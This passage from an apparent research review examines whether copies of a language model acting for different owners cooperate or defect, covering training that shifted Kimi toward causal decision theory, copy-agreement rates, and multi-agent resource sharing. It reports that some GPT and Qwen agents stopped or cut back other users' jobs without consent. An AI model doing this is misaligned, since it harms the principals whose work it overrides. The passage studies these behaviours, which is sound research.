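Training therefore makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. The method compares each answer with the others in its group while holding those others fixed, as causal decision theory (CDT) does. It never compares whole groups, even though a group that all cooperated would average 1 and a group that all defected would average 0. If all 16 answers in a group are the same, nothing changes, but a single defector in a cooperative group gets a large reward.

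After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from favouring only evidential decision theory (EDT) to favouring only CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterward.

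However, Kimi's new view of CDT apparently depended on how the researchers put the question. When they also asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training.

The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to detect, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on such games directly. Other influences may also counter the effect. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. But a developer that trained copies to bargain for different users might well score each copy on its own user's result, which could create similar, though probably weaker and less regular, pressure to defect.

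### How often copies choose alike

A delegate's beliefs about its copy may be wrong, so it also matters how often copies actually make the same choice. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as to name a city or a colour. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match a second player's answer or differ from it.

| Chance that two players give the same answer | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
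|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The task in which two copies must give different answers resembles Dai's problem of two programs that must do the same, except that here both copies have the same input and can't use it to tell themselves apart. One model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer as its copy 93 per cent of the time when it was supposed to differ. Telling models that they faced an identical copy affected what they wrote about the other player but had little effect on how often they succeeded.

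The models matched less often when Ballestero's team gave them different personas based on the human players. Pairs of different models with no reason to match did so 36 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for copies.

These are rates of agreement, so they don't measure r. The two players also always wanted the same result, unlike rival shops. Ballestero and colleagues contrast their findings with the used-car experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, where buyers and sellers had conflicting interests and deals between AI agents were no more uniform than deals between people.

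*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how a small difference in inputs can make agents less likely to choose the same action. In each group, nine agents each sent a request to A or B, or waited. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to A and at least two to B. In some groups each agent saw its own number, while other groups saw one shared number or none. With one model, 158 of 216 requests went to A when agents had individual numbers, compared with 160 without them. But choices within groups varied more with individual numbers, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job.

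Two shops that both use a language model may also behave very differently, because the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. All did fairly well at coordination, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

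Upgrading a model can also change how often it cooperates by a large amount. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, while it rose with newer versions of Google's models. If one shop upgraded and its rival did not, the two delegates could become much less alike without either owner changing a prompt.

Affonso's games ran for several rounds, so cooperation could come from reciprocity rather than an evidential link. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten, then never in the last, when nobody could retaliate. Some of the games gave the players unequal roles, but the study compares models and doesn't examine principals with different interests. Models that cooperated a lot in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when they bargained, so a delegate's willingness to cooperate with an equal may be weak evidence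 of how it would divide an unequal gain.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compares models by their internal representations instead of their answers. Across 276 model pairs and eight games, pairs with more similar representations cooperated more. Similarity is therefore a useful predictor of cooperation, but this result does not show whether the models were reasoning about their similarity.

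### One agent per user, or one for everyone

The clearest evidence about copies with different principals comes from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). Every agent in a team ran on the same model but acted for a different user, who had their own requests. The agents had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that received every user's requests and acted for them all.

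In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, a team whose agents could message one another achieved 30 per cent, and a team without messages achieved 7 per cent. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32, 12 and 2 per cent. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

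GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 never did. Trials with such interference usually ended with more valuable work done overall, but as in Game 2, one principal can lose even when the total is higher.

Conflicting interests weren't the only cause of the teams' failures. In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and someone nearly always sent it to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the message in its context only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it checked out. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 trials with a rule that agents had to read every message before checking out, 73 per cent honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the rule.

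Shared information helped in another setting, where four users wanted their code fixes merged before a deadline and there wasn't time for all of them. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 92 per cent for the coordinator. When every agent also received the release manager's order of priorities, which gave them a common rule for deciding whose work came first, the teams reached about 97 per cent.

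Unlike most of the other experiments, the one by Paliskara and colleagues varied both what users asked for and what they stood to lose. But it didn't test what agents do when they learn that the others are similar. The agents also took many steps and could often communicate, so the results can't separate the effect of an evidential link from the effects of messages, delays or poor planning.

### A test with unequal principals

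Kundu and colleagues used only symmetric games and gave both players the same instructions, as did the researchers who trained Kimi. A more informative experiment would have copies of one model play each other in the original game, Game 1 and Game 2. It would vary the owners' instructions separately from the payoffs, and would show some delegates both owners' prompts and others only their own. It would also record each principal's payoff separately, to show whether cooperation had turned into a transfer from one principal to the other.

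To measure r, the researchers could write 200 versions of the story, with different goods and shop names, run the model 20 times on each side of each version, and use the covariance formula to work out how well its cooperation rate for A predicts its rate for B. Running one pair of prompts many times would not measure r, because the samples would be independent. If the model cooperated 90 per cent of the time on both sides in half of the stories, and 10 per cent on both sides in the rest, r would be 0.64 for a delegate that didn't know which kind of story it was in. If it cooperated 90 per cent of the time for B in every story, r would be zero.

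The experiment could also show how models use a similarity score. Suppose both delegates learn, correctly, that r is 0.6. The table gives the payoffs to A and B under three ways of using that information.

| What both delegates do | Original game | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with any counterpart that is similar enough | 1, 1 | 1, 9 | −2, 9 |
| Compare r × b with c for their own principal | 1, 1 | 5, −1 | 2, −1 |
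| Make that comparison, then allow for what the other will do | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three give the same result in the original game, so an experiment with equal payoffs can't distinguish them. Gemini's behaviour so far fits either of the first two rows, because it cooperated based on coin tosses but also lowered its threshold when cooperation became more valuable. In Game 2, A's owner would lose 2 under the first and gain 2 under the second.
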